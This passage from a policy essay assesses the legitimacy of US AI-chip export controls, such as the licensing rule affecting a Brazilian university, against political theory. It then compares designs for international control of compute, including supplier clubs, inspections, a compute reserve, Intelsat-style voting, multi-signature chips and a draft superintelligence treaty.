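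A privacy test covers Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect but not their chokepoint effect, because cutting someone off requires no information about individuals. An office that refused every chip application from a country without reading any of them would pass the test.

### A university in Brazil

Brazil is one of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for licensing. If a Brazilian federal university orders a single server with eight H100s for cancer research, the supplier applies for a licence. No official reads the researchers' files or asks who they are, but the university cannot change Brazil's export controls or its government's cooperation with Washington, which are among the factors BIS considers, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

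If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it has to tell the supplier why, as far as secrecy allows, but it doesn't have to tell the university. The supplier can appeal, but only to the official who runs BIS. Brazil's government can comment on the rule, but it has no formal way to appeal against the country's place on the list.

Sources disagree about why Brazil is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule "never explains why" and suspects the cause is a project in the port of Pecém. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026), the US government cites the rapid growth of Brazil's data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business, and does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. Exame links the Pecém project to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In either case, the reason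 concerns the country rather than the buyer, so the university has no accusation against it to rebut.

Brazil has so far lost assured access to the chips, but not the chips themselves. Its government stresses that the rule is not a ban, and nobody yet knows how quickly BIS will decide. According to Exame, the software trade association ABES warns that universities and research centres may suffer. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) adds that the rule could affect the Brazilian federal government's purchase of a supercomputer.

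The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have been better for the university. It exempted small orders, such as those from universities and medical institutions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*. The limit for exempt orders was the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year. The November rule removed the exemption, according to Holland & Knight.

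The 2025 rule left some democracies without a clear explanation of their status. Poland's embassy asked Washington why the country was in the second tier, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). The Polish research institute PISM found the criteria for the top tier unclear in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*. The practical effect on Poland would have been small at first, since it had about 5,000 advanced chips, mostly in universities and research centres, and a limit of 50,000.

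*U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*, from the Swiss policy group CH++, makes a more alarming calculation. If Switzerland's 20 largest companies each used 500 chips, they would take 60 per cent of the national allowance of 16,500 a year. But orders of 500 chips would have fallen under the small-order exemption, so the allowance was less tight than this calculation implies. These countries escaped the rule because industry and American allies protested, not through a procedure for contesting it.

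### Power without a check

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) helps explain why the Brazilian university has a complaint even if BIS approves its server. Pettit thinks that people are free only if nobody dominates them, whereas on a common view they are free as long as nobody interferes with them. One party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the other's interests and opinions.

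For Pettit, a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. A citizen who obeys a law that she can contest is restricted but not dominated. A privacy test covers what officials do to people, while his idea also covers what officials could do without having to answer for it.

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia still depends on BIS even though it has a licence. In October 2025 it took ownership of the Nvidia chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer under conditions that BIS had attached to the export licence, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025). The manufacturer had expected the whole machine to be running in 2023, according to insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’* (2022). Licensing could explain the delay, but so could technical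 or supply problems. Outsiders cannot easily find out the cause because BIS keeps licence files confidential.

Pettit also observes that dominated people learn to flatter those who have power over them. Governments have a similar incentive. According to TRENDS, a country that aligns with the United States in return for chips accepts that its future access depends on staying aligned. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, calls the American security case serious but argues that the licence makes trade with Brazil permanently subject to political authorisation.

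BIS does more than withhold American goods, because it can also forbid a Taiwanese manufacturer to supply a willing Brazilian buyer. This is the better answer to the objection that nobody has a right to buy American chips, and that a shop that declines a sale does not dominate its customer. Pettit accepts that withholding something can count as interference in some cases, such as when a pharmacist refuses an urgently needed medicine without good reason, but few buyers need chips that urgently.

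Pettit's "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010) extends the argument against domination to relations between states, but mainly for states that represent their people. Brazil's elected government can claim this protection for itself. A dictatorship has a weaker claim, although its citizens may lose just as much.

Pettit thinks people can contest power only if decision-makers give reasons that others can challenge, everyone affected has a way to object, and an impartial body hears the objection. Laws should also be general, public and not retroactive. Parts of the November rule do not meet these conditions well. WilmerHale explains that BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. National Law Review describes BIS's claims about past rentals to Chinese companies as a retroactive prohibition that may surprise many companies.

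### Legitimacy across borders

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, consider when international bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to make rules and attach costs to breaking them. BIS is a national agency, but its rules bind foreign companies, so the same question arises. In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), they propose several conditions:

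- Democratic states consent to the institution and continue to do so.
- It is minimally acceptable morally, meaning that it does not persist in serious injustices such as violations of basic human rights.
- It brings comparative benefit. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of change.
- It has integrity, with no large and lasting gap between its conduct and its stated aims and procedures.
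- It is open to correction, so that outsiders can get reliable information and challenge its goals as well as its performance.

Buchanan and Keohane warn that a weak state's consent may not be voluntary if stronger states make the consequences of refusing too severe. The November rule threatens to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, so later cooperation by Brazil and Malaysia would be poor evidence of consent. The Entity List has trouble meeting Buchanan and Keohane's integrity condition, because the US government suspended part of the list's enforcement during trade talks.

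Both authors treat moral acceptability, benefit and integrity as matters of degree. The more of these standards an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to obedience. A graded judgment suits a compute regime better than a pass-or-fail test, although some failures are too serious for strengths elsewhere to offset.

### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards of their own for governments that use compute to control AI. Regulators should:

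1. leave small-scale AI computing and other kinds of computing alone
2. use methods and technologies that preserve privacy
3. apply compute controls only to harms so large that penalties afterwards would not be enough
4. review the controlled technologies, the thresholds and the results at least once a year
5. build legal limits and procedures into every control, in statute if possible

The law could limit which controls a regulator may use, what information it may request and whom it may regulate. The procedures include public comment, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors, court review, advisory boards and public reports.

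The November rule's fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve, which is a clear argument for yearly review.

Only one of the paper's five guardrails concerns privacy, so the paper never treated privacy as a sufficient test. Its main gap is that it describes the procedures as domestic and gives a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil no formal role in them. It leaves the position of countries caught between great powers as a question for further research.

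### Eight tests and three arrangements

These theories suggest eight tests that an outsider could check from documents:

- Bounded scope: does the regime cover only large-scale AI computing and serious risks? (Sastry and colleagues)
- Published reasons: do officials explain their rules and refusals in terms that others can dispute? (Pettit)
- Independent appeal: can someone outside the agency overturn a decision? (Pettit; Sastry and colleagues)
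- Equal treatment of competitors: do companies that sell to the same customers face the same conditions? (Pettit, since a fair rule considers everyone's interests)
- Separation from commercial interest: do those who decide gain nothing from the result? (Buchanan and Keohane on integrity)
- A voice for those bound abroad: can foreign companies and governments object before a rule binds them? (Buchanan and Keohane on consent)
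- Public records: can outsiders check how officials apply the rules? (Buchanan and Keohane on correction)
- An expiry date: does the regime end unless someone justifies it again? (Buchanan and Keohane on comparative benefit; Sastry and colleagues on review)

The table applies the tests to the November 2026 rule, the US policy on selling H200s to China, and a law that would make cloud providers screen AI developers, as Heim and colleagues proposed. "Unclear" means the answer depends on how lawmakers write the law.

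| Test | November 2026 rule | H200 licences for China | Cloud screening duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope | Partly: only advanced chips, but a single server for Brazil needs a licence | Met: performance limits and a cap on volume | Met: only customers with enough compute for the most advanced models |
| Published reasons | Partly: BIS explains the rule in public, but not individual refusals | Partly: the criteria are public, but not individual refusals | Unclear: providers might not have to explain a suspension |
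| Independent appeal | Not met: appeals go to the head of BIS | Not met: appeals go to the head of BIS | Partly: the proposal includes an appeal, but no deadline |
| Equal treatment of competitors | Not met: American-owned buyers avoid the five-country licence | Partly: same limits for every seller, but the cap favours those with large American sales | Partly: providers' own AI teams count as customers, but providers check them |
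| Separation from commercial interest | Partly: no payment, but BIS also promotes American technology | Not met: the US government receives 25 per cent | Not met: a provider may profit from delaying a rival |
| Voice for those bound abroad | Partly: foreigners can comment, but the rule already applies | Not met: BIS took no comments before the policy applied | Unclear: lawmakers might not consult foreign customers |
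| Public records | Not met: licence files are confidential | Not met: licence files are confidential | Unclear: providers might not have to publish suspensions |
| Expiry date | Not met: it lasts until BIS changes it | Not met: it lasts until BIS changes it | Unclear: the proposal sets no end date |

Some of the marks are debatable. The November rule's control on serving Chinese-owned customers applies to American data centre operators abroad as well as their foreign competitors, so it passes the equality test better than the five-country licence does. The mark for commercial interest rests partly on the announcement by BIS (2026), which combines the security purpose with a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Any agency that both restricts and promotes an industry has to trade one aim against the other. The screening duty has fewer outright failures partly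 because nobody has written it into law yet.

H200 licensing has the clearer limits of the two existing arrangements, but also the more direct financial conflict of interest. A government can sell its permission even when the scope of its control is narrow. The lack of public records is more damaging than it looks because it hides other failures. Without those records, nobody can show whether BIS keeps Brazilian universities waiting longer than Israeli ones, or approves one chipmaker's applications more readily than another's.

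### Secrecy and speed

Governments have good security reasons to apply a rule before public comment and to keep some evidence secret. Published evidence may reveal an informant or an intercepted message, and advance notice gives buyers time to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with foreign high-bandwidth memory. But these reasons do not justify leaving the rule without outside review for years.

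American courts have already required some openness in a security case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, though the government kept its classified evidence secret. But Ralls won because it had constitutionally protected property in the United States, which a Brazilian university waiting for a server does not have.

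The United Nations offers a closer model for people abroad. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's highest court annulled the measure against him in 2008 because the EU had given him no reasons or hearing. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council. The sanctions list stayed in operation throughout these changes.

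An ombudsperson for chip licences could work similarly, with access to secret files and a deadline. The need for speed is also a weak excuse for BIS, given how long the agency took to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

### Could any regime pass?

Another objection is that eight conditions would stop any regime from starting. They would if each gave someone a veto. If China had to consent to controls aimed at Chinese companies, no such controls would exist. Those abroad who are bound by a rule should therefore have a voice in the form of a hearing and a reasoned reply, but no right to block it.

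Equal treatment also has a drawback, because BIS has better reason to trust Amazon in Malaysia than an unknown operator there. But BIS could judge operators by their security instead of their nationality. It could previously do this through the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which let it vet a foreign data centre once and then allow it to receive chips without a separate licence each time. Holland & Knight lists this authorisation among the provisions that the November rule removed.

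Other conditions are easy to meet. BIS could publish how many AI chip licence applications from each country it has approved, refused and left pending, without naming any applicant. Sastry and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, as a model for regular review. The law requires officials to review the list of controlled agents at least every two years, and the programme still functions.

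An expiry date may not end a regime's controls, because the government can find other legal authority to keep them in force. The Export Administration Act, the main US export control law before 2018, expired in 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force for another 17 years. An expiry date would therefore need a rule that officials must publish a new justification before renewing the controls, and preferably that Congress must vote on the renewal.

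A regime that fails several tests can still be better than none. If BIS's controls prevent a catastrophe that nothing else would prevent, Buchanan and Keohane's comparative benefit condition counts heavily in favour of the controls. The failures are then reasons to change the regime, starting with the easiest repairs, but not necessarily to abolish it.

### Privacy as a minimum condition

Privacy should be a minimum condition, because surveillance weakens the other protections and good procedures elsewhere could not make up for it. A company employee is less likely to tell a journalist about a corrupt licence if officials can read her messages, and a developer is less likely to appeal if the agency can search its files in response.

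The minimum privacy protection has to be specific, since the November rule already requires data centres to check who owns their customers. It could reasonably forbid routine collection of personal communications, or of what individuals compute, and exempt anyone who uses less than industrial amounts of compute from identity checks. It would allow ownership checks on large customers, but their intrusiveness would still count as one factor among several. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument might give up even this minimum to prevent the destruction of civilisation. That would be an argument for mass surveillance, and its supporters could no longer call the regime a middle path.

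Any regime meant to last should also include independent appeal. An emergency order could do without it for a few months, because a late appeal can still restore a university's access to chips, while officials cannot reliably recall personal information once they have shared it.

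## International control of compute

The United States sets most chip rules alone or through deals with individual allies, and the foreign companies bound by these rules have no vote. Several proposals would give other governments a formal share in the decisions. They differ in who votes, who can block a decision and what the members control. Most are based partly on an existing or past institution.

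| Design and model | Who votes | Who can block | What the members control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War supplier club (CoCom) | Member governments | Any member | Each member's exports of listed goods |
| Present supplier club (Wassenaar Arrangement) | Member governments | Any member can block a change to the list, but not another member's sale | A shared list of goods |
| Inspection (International Atomic Energy Agency) | A board of 35 governments | A majority of the board | Information about facilities |
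| Shared compute reserve | The governments that fund it | No agreed rule | When new chips reach the market |
| Joint AI project (CERN) | Each member, with one vote | Usually half the members | A shared laboratory and its models |
| Weighted consortium (Intelsat in 1964) | Members, by use of the system | The United States, or on some matters Europe | A shared commercial network |
| Chips that need several approvals | Holders of cryptographic keys | Any n − k + 1 of them | Whether each chip runs |

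### Supplier clubs

In a supplier club, exporting countries agree to withhold the same goods from the same buyers. The United States and its allies ran one against the communist states from 1949 to 1994, called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union had to ask the others, and any of them could block the sale. A chip club with the same rule would bind the United States too. Under such a rule, Japan or the Netherlands could have blocked Nvidia's H200 sales to China in 2026.

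CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no penalties of its own, so members who disagreed strongly could ignore it. In 1957 Britain stopped applying CoCom's stricter list for China, and other members followed while the United States kept its own embargo. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. A Japanese court and the US Congress punished the Toshiba companies.

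The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, accommodates disagreement by requiring less of its members. The 42 members agree on a control list by consensus, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. For more sensitive goods, a member that approves a sale similar to one another member recently refused must notify the others. Russia is a member, and this has made it hard to agree on new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States therefore introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools in September 2024 in parallel with like-minded governments, without waiting for agreement in Wassenaar. Taiwan is not a member, so a chip-control group with the same membership would leave out the most important foundry.

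*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which chip-exporting states would withhold the best chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". No such group with binding votes exists yet. The Dutch and Japanese controls rest on an unpublished understanding with the United States. In the Pax Silica declaration, signed in December 2025, the United States and partners including Japan and South Korea promised to cooperate on AI supply chains but did not create a common licence.

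A club of supplier states would share power mostly among states that already have some. CoCom's rule would give the Netherlands a say over Washington's decisions, but it would leave Malaysia worse off, because a Malaysian buyer refused by one supplier could no longer try another.

### Inspection without control of supply

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its board decides most questions by majority, including whether a country has broken its commitments. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them.

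An international AI agency would count chips and check how they are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which owners declare which chips they have and where. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further, proposing that hardware report its computation directly to the agency. The agency and its member states would agree on limits, which each country would then make law. Members would also act as a supplier club, denying high-end chips to countries that stayed out.

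An international AI agency modelled on nuclear inspections might repeat their unequal treatment of states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, while the five states it recognises as having them volunteer some of their civilian sites for inspection. If an AI agency exempted the states with the largest computing clusters, it would monitor Brazil's supercomputer more closely than the data centres in Virginia.

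### A compute reserve and a joint laboratory

Sastry and colleagues describe one version of a reserve that would control the pace of AI by buying chips. One government or several would buy most or all cutting-edge chips at market prices, then resell them or rent them out. Every six months, the operators would review whether safety measures had kept up. If not, the operators might deliver half of each order and keep the rest until the next review. The reserve could not slow work done on chips that customers already had.

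Buying six months of supply at the shipment rate of late 2025 would cost $108 billion. This uses Epoch AI's assumed price for a B300, which works out at roughly $12,000 for the computing power of one H100. The half kept back would tie up $54 billion, and those chips would lose almost $9 billion in value during the six months if the price of computation falls by 30 per cent a year. The operators could recover some of that loss by renting the chips out for less risky work.

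Sastry and colleagues warn that a compute reserve might give too much power to member states or to the individual officials who run it. They compare it with central banks, which lawmakers often shield from party politics. But a reserve that vetted its buyers would choose which companies it served, while a central bank does not usually choose which companies may borrow.

A smaller reserve could protect buyers instead. The IAEA owns a store of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. A similar reserve of compute could rent time to a university whose US licence was delayed, although the United States would have to promise not to block the rentals.

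In a joint project, states would pool money for a large cluster and possibly train frontier models on it. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote and pays according to its national income. Sastry and colleagues think rival states could build trust by raising their contributions in steps, because a country that spends heavily on the shared project has less left for a secret one of the same size. They also suggest that the project could pause if any member raised serious safety concerns. That would give every member a temporary veto, whereas CERN usually decides by majority.

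A CERN for AI has been called potentially "one of the most radical expansions" of international organisations' power in history. CERN's own record also gives reason for concern. It cooperated with Soviet scientists from 1967, but its members ended the cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Particle physicists could continue their work elsewhere, but a country expelled from a project with a monopoly on the best AI would have nowhere else to get it.

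### How the American share of Intelsat fell

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI) internationally. AGI here means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

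Members had votes in proportion to their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, counted as use. A limit on newcomers' votes meant the US share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the vote on top of its own. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so the Europeans could block a decision by voting together. But on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three allies, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

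The founding agreement also required a renegotiation. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent however much the country used the system. The organisation gradually took over management from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. The United States had expected to lose influence, and accepted this in return for a quick agreement and control over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

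A second essay, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, applies the Intelsat model to AI. A small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside it. The United States could then decide any question settled by simple majority, so its allies' influence would depend on how many decisions needed a larger one. Intelsat's members could use their own satellites or undersea cables if it treated them badly, and from the 1970s many did, but the ban on outside training would leave members of the AI project without a similar alternative.

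### Chips that need several signatures

The designs so far depend on governments obeying decisions they dislike. Multi-party approval would instead enforce the vote through the hardware. A chip would start a large job, or keep running, only if enough parties had signed an approval with their cryptographic keys.

Suppose there are n key-holders and a job needs k signatures. If n − k + 1 of them refuse, only k − 1 can still sign, which is one too few. Any group of n − k + 1 can therefore block:

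3 of 5: 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 can block

4 of 5: 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 can block

Raising the requirement from three signatures to four makes it harder for a few corrupt or careless holders to approve a dangerous job, but easier for a few to stop a harmless one. The table is based on the assumption that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly signing a dangerous job and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a safe one, independently of the others.

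| Rule | Needed to approve | Needed to block | Dangerous job approved | Safe job blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four of five signatures instead of three makes wrongful approvals about 19 times rarer and wrongful blocks almost ten times as common. The stricter rule is worthwhile if a dangerous computing job could kill millions, but not if the signatures govern ordinary commercial work.

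Governments would rarely vote independently. If the five holders were the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, China and an international agency, a 3-of-5 rule would let the three allies approve their own jobs and refuse every Chinese one. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the allies would also need the approval of China or the agency, but any two of them could still block Chinese jobs. Any two holders could also use that rule to refuse harmless jobs until they got a trade concession.

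Another design choice is what happens when a signature is missing. Buterin's emergency switch needs weekly signatures from three bodies to keep chips running, so any one of them can stop every chip. If each body accidentally missed one week in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance of a worldwide stoppage within a year would be about 14 per cent. Requiring only two signatures would cut that chance to about 0.02 per cent, but no single body could then stop the chips in an emergency.

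Signatories also have to know what they are approving. Sastry and colleagues note that details of a training run may be commercial secrets, so they suggest research into cryptographic proofs that would confirm one fact about a run without revealing the rest. They think only extreme cases might justify the mechanism. The chipmaker might also administer the system and supply the chip's internal software. Nvidia, or a government able to give it orders, could then perhaps unlock chips without the required signatures.

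### Why the Baruch Plan failed

An ambitious attempt to share control of a dangerous technology came in 1946, when an American committee proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the United Nations, added that violators should face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto.

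The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons before discussing enforcement, and he refused to give up the veto. The United States would not surrender its bombs until controls were working. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets showed no sign of negotiating seriously, and one of their diplomats privately said that Moscow wanted freedom to pursue its own policies. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Columbia Journalism School's *1946*), but by early 1947 the plan had failed.

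The Americans also wanted the commission to answer to the General Assembly, where most members sided with them, while the Soviets insisted on the Security Council, where they had a veto. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, concludes that support for radical schemes of control can be broad but "tenuous and cynical".

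Chip control has the same sequencing problem as nuclear control. Washington could not safely relax export controls until Beijing had revealed and registered its chips, but Beijing would have little to gain from registering them until Washington relaxed the controls. Stages could help, with Washington allowing the export of a small tranche of chips for each verified declaration. But the American plan for nuclear control in 1946 also had stages, and the Soviet Union objected that it would be under inspection while the United States still had the bomb.

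### A draft treaty with two vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed recent proposal. Its authors fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, and want to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to approve every new decision. A technical body led by a director-general would run inspections. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

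The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a quarter of what the updated DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre, so either country could stop any such run anywhere. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could not quickly complete a large training run in secret.

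The present American rule requires a licence for the Brazilian university's server with eight H100s, but the treaty would exempt it if Brazil joined. Brazil's government would have more to worry about, because its planned supercomputer would probably need monitoring and two foreign powers could each forbid a large training run on it. If Brazil did not join, members would deny it chips.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. Governments would ban some work on AI and monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. By the proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but this is still surveillance of individuals and moves the treaty away from the middle path.

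The paper accepts that the political will does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the system could help authoritarian governments. It responds that the present race could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

Taiwan would be awkward for any treaty that includes China. The draft treaty suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

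### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China are far from adopting any of these designs. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Greek site InfoCom reported that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

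Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American remote access rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He added that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips for China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The military understanding goes beyond the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding covers who may have chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

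At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI (Interfax-Ukraine). At the previous year's summit, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). As in 1946, each government favours an arrangement that would give it the advantage.

An incident channel has some value even without shared control of compute, because it might stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It might also be a first step, since arms control has often begun with communication, but it gives no one power over who can get compute.

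### Does sharing control make it legitimate?

International control could give people abroad a say in the rules that bind them, depending on who gets the votes. The draft treaty would give the United States and China a veto each, which would protect them from each other. The vetoes would not protect a Malaysian company, which would need the consent of both governments instead of only that of the United States, as it does now. By the standards in the previous section, the regime would be better balanced between the superpowers but possibly less legitimate for everyone else.

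Giving every country an equal vote would not solve this, because the states that own the chips could leave. *Lit review of some international organisations*, a survey of voting rules, finds that weighted votes make powerful states more willing to join but lead to lower compliance and a higher risk that weaker states are exploited. Votes matter most when the voter also has something the others need. Developing countries had some leverage over the United States in the 1960s because satellites needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by one vote per country. For AI, that leverage might come from electricity, sites for data centres and minerals. A right of appeal would protect a country with none of these better than a vote, because the other countries would outvote it.

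Vetoes are less of an obstacle if the rules produce a tolerable result when members cannot agree. If Wassenaar members deadlock over controlling a good, it stays uncontrolled, whereas deadlock in the draft treaty's Executive Council leaves its limits in place. That is safer if the treaty's drafters are right about the danger but very harmful if they are wrong, since either government could block an end to the halt indefinitely.

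The most serious objection is that a single body controlling the world's compute could become tyrannical. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first project to develop AGI might grow into a world government. It recommends a coalition of democracies with temporary rules, so that the founders do not settle everything at once. Intelsat's compulsory renegotiation is a precedent, but members other than the United States had bargaining power in 1969 because they were acquiring their own satellite technology. Members of an AI monopoly might have none by the time of the review. A regime that only inspects, or that can block large training runs but cannot train models itself, poses much less of this risk than a joint project with exclusive rights.

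### Why the holder of a chokepoint would share it

The United States could run its compute controls alone, so it needs a reason to give other governments a vote. It had self-interested reasons to share satellite communications through Intelsat, a multinational consortium, although it led in the technology and nobody forced it to share. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or allow them. It also wanted to prevent AT&T, which dominated American international calls, from owning the system. A president worried about the power of a leading AI company might find a multinational consortium useful for the same reason.

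The United States depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites. It could not build the best chips without ASML or TSMC, so giving the Netherlands a formal vote would recognise power that the Dutch government partly has already. In exchange, the United States would get a commitment that a later Dutch government would find harder to abandon than an unpublished understanding.

Sharing may also be worth more to the United States now than later, because it will have less to offer in return for inspections of Chinese data centres if China eventually makes its own advanced chips. A government that expects its advantage to fade should trade some of it for permanent rules, as the United States did with Intelsat. China, by contrast, has reason to wait if it expects its own production to catch up. Stalin saw the bomb in roughly the same way.

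Trump appears to expect the American lead to last, and if it does, his refusal to share makes sense. Sharing would make more sense if his government came to fear AI itself more than Chinese AI. American export controls do not restrain American companies, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept limits that bound only China. A promise to share could still prove weak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them. The United States would still have most of the chips on its own territory and could pass a law to take back the control it had given up by treaty.
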